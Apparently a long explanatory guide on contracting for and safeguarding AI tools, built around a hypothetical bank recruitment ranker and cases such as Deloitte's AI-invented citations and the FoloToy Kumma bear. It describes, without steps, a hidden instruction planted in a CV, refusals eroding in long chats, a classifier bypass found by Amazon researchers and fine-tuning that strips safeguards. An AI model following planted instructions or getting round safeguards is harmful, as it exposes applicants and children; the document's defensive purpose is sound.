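In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte described two uses of AI. Deloitte had proposed using the tool on the department's account to analyse the welfare system's computer code, and the department agreed after assessing the proposal, which covered the risks and how Deloitte would reduce them. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own assistant built on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte linked the false citations to this second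 use.

The client's tool therefore probably did not invent the references. The only AI use that Deloitte listed among its additions to the revised report's methodology was the code analysis, which the client had approved, so readers did not learn about the use that went wrong.

This only partly answers Rudge. Nobody has shown that the code analysis was wrong, and both Deloitte and the department stand by the recommendations. But Deloitte said in its letter that staff reviewed the output of both the code tool and MyAssist, and admitted that the review missed errors. A client in that position should ask how the reviewers checked the findings about the code.

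### What the contract required

The department hired Deloitte through a government panel, a list of approved consultancies that have accepted standard terms. The released letters indicate that Deloitte had to deliver a statement of assurance and a final report, that the last payment depended on the final report meeting professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had to notify the government of "significant events". A code of conduct for suppliers had also applied since July 2024, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025).

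None of the letters cites a contract clause on AI. The government had optional model clauses on suppliers' use of AI, but Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* dates the updated version to 17 March 2025, almost three months after Deloitte started work.

The department therefore relied on the quality standard and on Deloitte's own rules. In a letter of 8 September (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), it noted that Deloitte had admitted its staff did not follow the firm's policy on telling clients about AI. It demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed.

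The letter also disputed Deloitte's written statement to the Finance Department that the employment department knew "the nature and cause of the errors". The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause.

| Duty | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which AI tools the project may use | Department | It approved a tool for code analysis |
| Disclose each use of AI | Deloitte, under its own policy | It disclosed the code analysis in advance, but not the work on citations |
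| Check AI output against the sources | Deloitte | Its review corrected some errors and missed others |
| Check the report before accepting it | Department | Staff found broken links and page-number faults |
| Explain the errors to the client | Deloitte | Its first letter left out AI |
| Correct the report | Deloitte | It sent a new version on 26 September |

Deloitte told the Finance Department that it did not consider the errors serious enough to count as a significant event. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release, says the Finance Department first learned of the errors from the media. If a notice clause lets the supplier judge what is serious, the supplier can easily read it narrowly. The bank should require notice of any false statement that the consultancy finds in work it has delivered.

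### The check that the department could have made

On 1 July the department sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults in the draft's references, all broken links or problems with page numbers. The department's timetable gave staff until the end of 2 July to send any other comments. After the press enquiry, staff looked up the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Some had only a wrong date, but for others, staff wrote that the work did not exist or that they could not find it.

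A spot check in July would probably have been enough. The department's list runs to 141 footnotes, and Deloitte's first letter corrected 11 of them. If somebody had looked up 30 footnotes at random, the chance of hitting at least one of those 11 would have been:

1 − (130/141 × 129/140 × … × 101/112) ≈ 94%

Two footnotes also contained web addresses with stray fragments such as "+2", which look like leftovers from the source labels in ChatGPT's answers. In a later check, the department passed one of them as accurate.

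A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Deloitte replaced six references to one invented book with the same real book chapter, each time without page numbers. The chapter may support all six passages, but someone has to read it to check. Whenever a recommendation depends on a source, the bank should ask for the page number and the supporting text.

In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised. Deloitte accepted in a letter that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the Finance Department was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the supplier code. Employment officials said they might seek more money from Deloitte if it had. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte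 and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

### The Canadian report

In November 2025 the Canadian news outlet the Independent found similar errors in a 526-page report on health care staffing that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the report cited invented papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report in eight instalments.

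Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of citations, and that it stood behind its recommendations. That assurance is harder to accept where a false paper supports a cost-effectiveness estimate, because an error in the estimate could change what the government buys. Paoli found no public information about a refund.

Paying in instalments protects a client only if it checks the work before each payment. In Australia, the department could at least cite a quality condition on the final payment.

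The province's accountancy body could not help either. According to Canadian Accountant, it said in May 2026 that it could not investigate because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a different legal entity from Deloitte LLP. Deloitte's Australian letters also state that the network's member firms are legally separate and not liable for one another. A client should find out which company will sign the contract and whether any professional body supervises that company, and should not assume that one member firm will hear about another's mistakes. The Canadian report came out in May 2025, before the Australian one.

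### What governments changed

Australia changed the forms its departments use to hire consultancies. An email from the Department of Finance describes new templates for requesting quotes, which require a department to allow or refuse AI. If the department allows it, bidders must say which systems they will use, for what and how much, and how they will handle data. The work order then limits the consultancy to approved systems and requires it to check their output and keep detailed records. The Department of Finance's *MAS Panel User Guide* (2025) already had a section on suppliers' AI use in November 2025.

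Under a wider plan for AI in the Australian public service, all suppliers on two consultancy panels will have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

The new forms do not encourage departments to refuse AI. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The guide also recommends milestone payments. It tells departments to use the panel's order template, although the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), part of the underlying agreement, says the template is not mandatory.

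The US General Services Administration issued AI purchasing rules for new contracts after releasing a draft in March. Will describes the rules as a step before formal rulemaking (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), and Robles says they start on 19 October (*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

### How much disclosure to ask for

Australia's model clauses require a supplier to get written approval before using an AI system to provide any goods or services. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, points out that this covers even background research and help with coding, and that approving each use separately could delay a large project. It also warns agencies against copying the clauses into contracts without working out how to apply them.

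A clause requiring disclosure only of "material" uses of AI might have missed the use that caused the trouble at Deloitte. Its team used AI for what it called publishing tasks, which a consultant could honestly have thought too minor to mention.

The bank could require the consultancy to get its approval before using any AI system that reads applicants' data, does analysis that supports a conclusion or writes compliance documents. For everything else, including formatting, the consultancy would only need to log the tool, the task and the person who checked the result. Each entry takes a minute to write, and the bank can use the log to decide what to check first.

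### Who answers for a faulty deliverable

Even with full disclosure, clients and vendors may disagree about who pays for a mistake. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes the usual arguments on each side.

The client argues that a vendor is responsible for its work whatever tools it used, because the vendor chose to use AI, picked the model and was best placed to test the result. To the client, a security hole left by an AI coding tool is no different from one left by a programmer.

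Vendors reply that AI output can be inaccurate and that results depend heavily on what the client supplies and how it uses the output. A financial model built on the client's wrong figures will give wrong answers, and the client may have skipped a review it promised to do. Vendors add that open-ended liability can be out of proportion to the fee, especially when the damage appears long after delivery.

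Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both sides, would divide the risk according to what each side controls. The vendor would promise that the deliverable meets its specification, that it used only approved AI tools and that it tested the result properly. The client would be responsible for its own data and instructions, for changes it makes later, and for decisions made without an agreed review. The first remedy for an ordinary defect would be to correct or redo the work, and the contract's general liability cap would apply to any claim for money.

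Under this division, Deloitte was responsible for the false citations in Australia, because it chose the tools for that task and the client did not know about them. Responsibility for the code analysis would be harder to assign if the analysis were wrong, because the client licensed and hosted the tool. Hosting gives a client some control over access and settings, but it does not make the client responsible for how consultants interpret the output. Deloitte proposed the method and sold its expert judgement, so it should still answer for the conclusions.

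The ranking tool raises a harder problem with the client's data. Suppose the bank supplies ten years of hiring decisions, and its recruiters used to reject people with career breaks. A competent builder of recruitment tools should expect bias in old hiring decisions and test for it, so the consultancy should not escape responsibility just by calling the bias a fault in the bank's data. The contract should excuse the consultancy only for faults in the data that the agreed tests could not reasonably have found.

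If the bank agrees that a recruiter will read every application before rejecting it, but recruiters have time for only a fifth of them, the consultancy may escape liability for most of the rejections. The bank should therefore test the review during acceptance, with as many applications as a real vacancy attracts.

### Testing and handing over a system

The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has clauses on incident notices, human oversight, logging, handover of data and a "circuit breaker" for switching the system off. It marks acceptance testing as optional, which may suit a standard office product but would be a poor choice for a tool that ranks people.

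The bank and the consultancy should agree on the tests and pass marks before the consultancy starts building the tool. Otherwise, they will be tempted to accept whatever score the finished tool gets. The bank should also withhold some old applications from the consultancy so that it cannot tune the tool to them.

The test that adds career breaks to old applications has to allow for chance changes in the rankings. The bank first ranks 200 unaltered applications several times to measure how far candidates move between runs. Suppose they move up or down by about four places, and the moves roughly cancel out. The bank then adds a career break to one application at a time and ranks the whole set again each time. If the altered candidates fall by 15 places on average, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the tool fails the test. The bank should record the exact model version with the results.

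At handover, the bank needs the ranking criteria, the full instructions to the model, the test applications and results, the technical documentation, the logs, and control of the cloud account. It also needs the suppliers' documents and the end date of each agreement. The consultancy should delete its copies of applicants' data unless it still has a reason to keep them.

In the Australian template, the buyer of a standard product refines it and monitors those changes. The seller does the monitoring if it also provides professional services or builds a custom system. A consultancy's monitoring normally stops when its contract ends, so the bank must pay for continued support or train its own staff before then.

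The AI Act limits this choice. From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment tool must monitor it after launch. If the consultancy is the provider, that duty continues after the project ends, so the contract should give the consultancy continued access to the results it needs. If the bank is the provider, it needs the right to call on the consultancy's knowledge, for instance when a new model version changes the rankings.

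Under another clause in the template, terms that a seller presents through an "I agree" button have no effect unless the buyer has accepted them in writing and they appear in the contract details. A consultancy using this template therefore has to negotiate the developer's usage policy into the contract. The bank could copy the clause so that it can read the rules before its recruiters have to follow them.

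### An acceptance checklist for the ranking tool

The bank should hold back a substantial last payment until its own staff have seen this evidence:

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The consultancy has disclosed its use of AI | A log of tools, tasks and checkers; the bank compares a sample with the project files |
| The documentation is true | A bank employee traces 30 randomly chosen statements to a test result, file or published source |
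| The rankings pass the agreed tests | Results for each pass mark, including on the applications held back, with the model version |
| Recruiters can review the rankings | A trial on a full-sized vacancy in which they spot deliberately misplaced candidates |
| The bank can run the tool alone | An engineer sets it up from the handed-over files and gets similar test results |
| The bank can explain a past ranking | Staff retrieve the log for one named application without help |
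| The bank can stop the tool | A timed drill with no consultant present |
| Somebody will monitor it | A named person with hours set aside, or a signed support contract |
| Departing consultants have no access | The account's current user list and written confirmation that they have deleted applicants' data |

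## Placing safeguards against misuse

The ranking tool could pass every acceptance test and still be easy to misuse. A recruiter might ask it which candidates are likely to take parental leave, or an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in a CV. The usage policies discussed earlier probably forbid the recruiter's question, but they don't stop anyone from asking it. Preventing misuse takes safeguards in the model, the tool and the bank's own procedures, and each firm can build only some of them.

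### What each firm can build

The developer's safeguards apply to every product that uses its model. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. These filters are often classifiers, separate AI systems that sort requests into harmless and suspicious. The developer can also check its customers and give only some of them a more powerful or less restricted version.

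These safeguards may do little about the parental leave question. Developers concentrate their filters on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a question about who might want time off looks like ordinary office work.

The consultancy can do more, because it knows what the tool is for. Its best safeguard is to leave out the chat box. If recruiters can only choose a vacancy and press a button, they can't ask the tool about parental leave. If they need to type questions, the consultancy can instruct the model to discuss only the ranking criteria. Models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so the consultancy should also filter the questions.

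The bank manages the people who use the tool. It can give each recruiter a separate account, tell recruiters what they may not ask the tool, and require someone to read each application before rejecting it.

| Safeguard | Who can build it | In the ranking tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and data choices | Developer | Little effect, because the risks come from ordinary office tasks | Useful knowledge may disappear too |
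| Refusals | Developer | The model may decline to guess who is pregnant | Rewording or a long conversation can get round them |
| Input and output filters | Developer, reseller or consultancy | Flag questions about health or family; remove hidden text from CVs | They block some legitimate requests |
| Access tiers and customer checks | Developer or reseller | Ask the consultancy what it is building | They identify the account holder, not the recruiters |
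| Narrow purpose | Consultancy | A button instead of a chat box | Recruiters may turn to another chatbot |
| Instructions | Consultancy | Rank only by the agreed criteria | The model may not follow them |
| Age limits | Consultancy | Unnecessary here, but essential in a toy | Users can give a false age |
| Tool permissions | Consultancy designs them, bank grants them | Read the applications for one vacancy | Broad access is easier to set up |
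| User accounts | Bank | One login for each recruiter | Colleagues share passwords |
| Staff rules | Bank | A short list of forbidden questions | People forget them |
| Human review | Bank | A recruiter reads each application before a rejection | Reviewers run out of time |

### How much the layers stop together

Firms often justify imperfect safeguards by pointing out that there are several of them. Suppose that people send a tool 1,000 harmful requests. The model's refusals stop 95% of them, the consultancy's filter stops 80% of those that remain, and the bank's reviewers stop half of the rest. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any set of layers:

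1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 5

Only 5 requests get through. But this assumes that the filter works well on requests that have already got past the model, and those are likely to be the best disguised. If the filter stops only 30% of them, the result is:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 17.5

Now 17 or 18 requests get through, more than three times as many, although every safeguard is still in place.

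The consultancy could easily miss this. Suppose it tests its filter separately from the model on all 1,000 requests, and the filter stops 800. Those 800 may include 785 of the 950 requests that the model would have refused anyway, and only 15 of the 50 that it would have answered. The consultancy can truthfully report that its filter stops 80% of the requests, but nearly all of those blocks duplicate the developer's work.

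When firms rely on one another for safeguards, they are more likely to miss the same requests. A developer with thousands of business customers leaves integrators to decide what is suitable for children or recruiters. The integrator has read about the developer's safety tests, so it assumes the model will refuse any seriously harmful request and spends its own budget on features. The client assumes the two specialist firms have dealt with the problem. A request that each firm expects another to handle may meet no working safeguard.

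If the consultancy builds its filter from the same model that does the ranking, the same disguise will often fool both. Other companies' products that use the model can have the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to check whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could make a model's effects severe or catastrophic.

The consultancy should therefore test the layers in the order a request reaches them. It should collect the harmful requests that the model answers, run the filter on those, and give the ones the filter misses to the bank's reviewers. It should repeat the test when the developer releases a new version of the model, because if the model refuses different requests, different requests will reach the filter.

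### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma, a talking teddy bear, is a real example of how these gaps arise. The Singapore toymaker FoloToy was the integrator, and OpenAI supplied the default model. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested the bear for its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four AI toys, one of which could not stay online long enough for a full test.

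| Toy | Model | Questions about dangerous objects | Longer conversations on adult topics | Where it was on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | GPT-4o by default; customers could choose others | Gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Sexually explicit | FoloToy's website |
| Grok (Curio) | Unclear; OpenAI and Perplexity may receive data | Refused most, but gave a place for plastic bags | Kept to clear limits | Curio's website, Amazon |
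| Miko 3 (Miko) | Unclear | Refused most, but gave places for matches and plastic bags | Kept no more than a few exchanges in memory | Walmart, Target, Kohl's, Amazon |
| Robot MINI | ChatGPT, according to its advertising | Not tested | Not tested | Little Learners |

In short conversations, all three working toys tended to avoid adult subjects or refer the user to a grown-up. Kumma's safeguards broke down in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. After a researcher introduced one sexual topic, the bear went into increasing detail and brought up topics nobody had mentioned. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but were surprised by how readily the bear continued.

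In August 2025, three months before the toy report, OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. A firm that put the model into a toy designed for long conversations had good reason to test whether the safeguards held up in them.

The other toys suggest that integrators can make a large difference. Miko 3 remembered very little from one question to the next, which probably made it a duller companion but also made its conversations less likely to drift. Curio's toy refused to discuss weapons even in a game about Norse warriors. These examples show that a toymaker could sell a talking toy with much firmer limits than Kumma's. They do not prove that the toymakers' own safeguards made the toys safer, because Murray and colleagues could not establish exactly which models the toys used.

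Kumma gave some of its worst advice, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, when the researchers switched the bear to a model from Mistral, a French developer, rather than OpenAI's. FoloToy let customers change models through a web page, and each model came with its own refusals. OpenAI could not detect or refuse requests that went to Mistral.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025 and announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* reports that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company had withdrawn its whole range of AI toys and started a safety audit. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the toy report, welcomed this but called it "far from a systemic fix", because plenty of other AI toys were still on sale.

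Kumma was back on sale by 27 November. Reports from around that time disagree about which model it used. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* found that FoloToy's website now mentioned Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on Kumma's web portal and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. Gizmodo saw a statement on FoloToy's site that its toys were "powered by GPT-4o".

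A parent checking which model their child's toy used could have found three different answers. These accounts may describe different days, different toys or pages that FoloToy had not updated, so the reported switch of supplier to Coze doesn't establish that every toy in the range had stopped using OpenAI's models.

FoloToy's audit led to improvements. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, the company says it tightened its rules on topics and added safeguards in its own cloud service that customers cannot change. That account is partly advertising, but *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested the Kumma bear and found in December that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes.

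### What each firm could have caught

OpenAI could have required FoloToy to describe its users before giving it access. OpenAI told PIRG that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use its models, yet companies were building those models into toys for much younger children. FoloToy's name suggested that it made toys. OpenAI could also have required the company to apply a filter suitable for children and submit the results of long test conversations.

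OpenAI might also have caught the problem while the bear was in use. It told PIRG that it gave customers tools to detect harmful content and monitored activity itself, although Murray and colleagues could not tell whether customers had to use the tools. A spokesperson told Veltman (2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*) that OpenAI monitored and enforced its rules for every developer using its service. The suspension followed PIRG's report, so this monitoring evidently did not lead OpenAI to act earlier. But there may have been little to detect if hardly anyone before the researchers had held such conversations with the bear.

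FoloToy had the easiest check to make. Its staff could have talked to the bear for an hour, as PIRG's researchers did, and repeated the test with every model on the menu. They could also have removed the menu, since few parents could judge how safe each model was for a child. The bear's improvement within weeks of the report suggests that FoloToy could have fixed much of the problem before selling any bears.

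Kumma's maker sold the bear through its own website, so PIRG's account of it includes no separate retailer, but shops sold some of the other toys. Before stocking one, a large retailer could ask for the intended age range, the name of the AI model and evidence that the toy had been tested in long conversations. It could also withdraw the toy if the maker changed models without telling it. A retailer might have found Robot MINI's connection fault by switching the toy on.

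The case also shows the limits of suspension as a safeguard. OpenAI could stop FoloToy from using its models, but it could not stop sales of the bear or fix the toymaker's own rules. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single model supplier by default. That protects families from a sudden loss of service, but it also means an unsafe product can stay on the market after a supplier objects. The most important safeguards in such a product are therefore those the toymaker applies to every model.

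### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to solve a different problem with its newest model, which was good at finding weaknesses in software. That ability helps both people who defend computer systems and people who attack them. If the model refused the same requests from everyone, it would either obstruct the defenders or help the attackers.

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these restrictions and initially went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic planned a separate programme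 for selected biologists that would lift the restrictions on biology and chemistry but keep those on cybersecurity.

Access has since become more systematic. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) introduced three levels of access for security teams, who apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same division for the latest version, in which anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

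This arrangement lets the developer match its safeguards to the customer, which training alone cannot do. A hospital's security team and a criminal may send identical requests, so the developer has to know something about the sender. But it checks the organisation, not each person who works there. If a security consultancy with access to Mythos built a tool for a client, the consultancy would first need to confirm that its access covered the client. The consultancy and client would then still have to decide which employees could use the tool.

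At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers mistakenly sent some harmless requests to the older model but took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% by August but still restricted work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

A firm that builds on Fable has to plan for these switches. Suppose the bank's tool ran on Fable and the bank advertised for a security tester. A strong candidate's CV might describe paid work breaking into computer systems with permission. If that triggered the cybersecurity classifier, the older model would assess that candidate while Fable assessed the others. The consultancy should record which model produced each score and, if the scores came from different models, rank the whole list again with one model.

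Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude models through its cloud service, found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity restrictions. Their report prompted the US government to issue an export control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. It considered the weaknesses in the demonstration minor and said other public models could find them too.

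The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable back the next day with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model for more than two weeks, and it behaved differently when it returned.

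Amazon's discovery shows the value of a tester outside the company that built the safeguard. Before launch, outside testers paid to find faults had spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards such a method in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. That strategy depends partly on storing customers' requests, though since November enterprise customers have been able to keep those requests on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

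### Safeguards in a model that anyone can download

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could not rely on access tiers for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights. It announced the model in October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November.

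Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

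Moonshot's decision to reduce the model's ability to write working attacks was still unusual. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says Moonshot was frank about how it measured and reduced this ability, and that such frankness is rare in a launch announcement. Moonshot also gave up some performance that it could have advertised. A developer that rents out its model can launch first and tighten a filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable, but Moonshot can improve only the next version once people have copies of the weights.

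The safeguards that remain after a download depend on where they were:

- **Training and data choices** stay in the weights. Somebody could teach the model the missing material, but would need suitable data, skill and computing power.
- **Refusals** also stay in the weights, but they are easier to remove. The fine-tuning experiment described earlier, in which ten harmful examples stripped a model's safeguards, shows how little training that can take.
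- **The developer's filters** run on its own computers, so they do not come with the download unless the developer publishes them separately and the user chooses to install them.
- **Access tiers, customer checks and suspension** no longer work, because the user doesn't need the developer's service.
- **The integrator's and client's safeguards** exist only if those firms build them.

A criminal who downloads the model won't build any of the safeguards in the last group. Against that user, the developer's choices before publication are almost the only protection in the model itself, which is the best argument for what Moonshot did. But removing knowledge from the model also hinders defenders, who may need it, and Moonshot can't restore it only for trusted customers because it publishes the same weights to everyone.

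The consultancy, by contrast, does not want to remove the safeguards. If it downloaded Kimi for the ranking tool, it would need to replace the missing filters with its own and repeat the layered tests. Removing hacking material from the training data would not stop a recruiter from asking about parental leave. If the consultancy rented the model from a reseller instead, it should ask which filters the reseller had added.

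### Limiting what a tool can reach

Some harmful requests will get past the safeguards on requests, and an attacker may take control of the tool itself. The client's protection then depends on what the tool has permission to do.

Whoever takes over an AI tool can use the access its owner gave it. If the tool can read job applications, the attacker can read them too, and if it can also approve payments, the attacker can take money.

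A model developer can do little to limit the damage a hijacked tool does in a client's systems. It doesn't know which of those systems hold money or personal data, and the tool's requests may look like normal work. The integrator can design the tool to need few permissions, but only the client can grant or refuse access to its own systems. When the client sets those permissions, it should therefore consider what an attacker could do with them as well as what the tool normally needs.

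The ranking tool needs to read the applications for an open vacancy and save a ranked list. It does not need to send emails, change applications, or open payroll records or customers' accounts. The consultancy may ask for access to the whole recruitment archive because that is quicker to set up. If the archive holds 500,000 applications and the vacancy has 300, limiting access to those 300 reduces the number exposed in a hijacking by more than 99.9%.

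The same limits help against the applicant with the hidden instruction. If the model follows it, the applicant may unfairly rise up the list, but the tool cannot email everyone's CV to a stranger if it cannot send email. If the bank later wants the tool to send rejections, a recruiter should approve each batch in a separate system that the tool cannot operate.

The bank should enforce these limits in the systems that hold the data. Telling the model to stay out of the payroll system is not enough, because an attacker who controls the tool can ignore or replace that instruction. Before launch, one of the bank's engineers should log in with the tool's account and try to open a payroll record. If the record opens, the bank should fix the account's permissions before any recruiter uses the tool.

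## Monitoring use after launch

Limiting what the ranking tool can access reduces the damage from misuse, but someone still has to notice it. Each firm can monitor a different part of the tool's work. The model developer or the cloud reseller sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model. The consultancy's software can record whole sessions, including any searches or other tools the model used. The bank knows whom it interviewed and who complained.

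Suppose a recruiter ranks the 300 applicants for a vacancy five times, changing the weights until a friend reaches the top ten. The reseller sees 1,500 ordinary requests to score a CV. The consultancy's session log shows one recruiter changing the weights four times in an hour, which is odd but might be innocent. Only the bank can find out that the successful candidate is the recruiter's friend.

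Biased rankings are even harder for developers and resellers to detect. They look for users who violate the rules, and no user has done so when a new model version ranks applicants with career breaks lower. Their monitoring can't replace the bank's own checks on who gets an interview.

### Who keeps the prompts, and for how long

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other firms' software uses its models. The logs can contain prompts, answers and the results of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

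Anthropic's default retention period is less clear. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company will delete prompts and outputs within 30 days. The newer *API and data retention* says the company does not retain them by default, except for its most capable models. A bank that cares about the difference should have the retention period written into its contract. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

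The exception covers all versions of Fable and Mythos. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, prompts and outputs from these models are kept for at least 30 days, whichever cloud the customer uses.

These are the standard terms for several ways of getting a model:

| Route | What the seller stores | For how long | Who looks for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
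| Anthropic directly, Fable models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Anthropic |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models | Only what a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and OpenAI's recent GPT models | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Google and the developer |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days | Google |

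By default, the logging in the last row does not apply to a customer that has negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud, as a large bank may well have done.

The terms also change quickly. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS did not store prompts or outputs for abuse detection and let no person read them. Model developers received anonymised classifier figures at most. In June, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Fable 5 to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. By November, AWS was storing Fable traffic itself without sharing it with developers, and its own staff reviewed flagged material where necessary. A consultancy that described the data flow to the bank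 in April would have had to correct its description in June and again by November.

Google and Anthropic give different accounts of where Fable 5 data goes on Google Cloud. Google requires customers to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data is kept in Google's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data where Google stores it. The bank still needs to know which company's staff can read a flagged CV, so the consultancy should ask both companies.

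On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which company monitors use depends on the model. Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. For deployments in the European Economic Area, Microsoft's human reviewers are also located there. When a customer uses Claude through Azure, Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers, outside Azure. If the bank switched from a GPT model to Claude on Azure, monitoring of its recruiters' use would therefore move from Microsoft to Anthropic.

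### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store prompts and outputs once the model has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to customers they approve. Their filters still check each request as it arrives, but the companies can't later compare that request with earlier ones or have a person read the conversation.

Even under the arrangement, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

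Zero retention also does not cover some features. To rank all 300 applications, the consultancy might naturally send them overnight as a batch. Anthropic stores batches for 29 days and does not block customers with zero retention from using them, so the applicants' CVs would be stored even though the contract provided for zero retention. OpenAI's batch service is not eligible for zero retention either, and it keeps data until the customer deletes it.

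Zero retention can end unnoticed when the consultancy hands the tool over to the bank. Anthropic approves zero retention for one organisation's account at a time, so if the consultancy has approval and the bank moves the tool to its own new account, the bank has to apply for its own approval.

OpenAI also makes customers who use zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. The consultancy may have asked for zero retention to protect applicants' privacy, without planning to keep its own logs. If a recruiter then misuses the tool, there may be no record of it.

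European customers are especially likely to be in this position. To have OpenAI store and process data in Europe, a customer must accept zero retention or one of three other arrangements, all of which limit what OpenAI stores or what its staff can read. A bank that only wanted its data to stay in Europe would also get less monitoring from OpenAI and have to make up for it.

### Blocking one person instead of everyone

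An integrator usually sends all its customers' requests through one account, using a secret key that identifies the integrator. Suppose 100,000 people use a product through one key and ten of them misuse it. The developer can see the harmful requests but not which of them came from the same person. It has three options:

- **Block the key.** This stops the ten, and also cuts off 99,990 people who did nothing wrong.
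- **Block nobody.** The product keeps working, and so does the misuse.
- **Ask the integrator** to find the ten. This works only if the integrator has kept its own records, answers quickly and isn't involved in the misuse.

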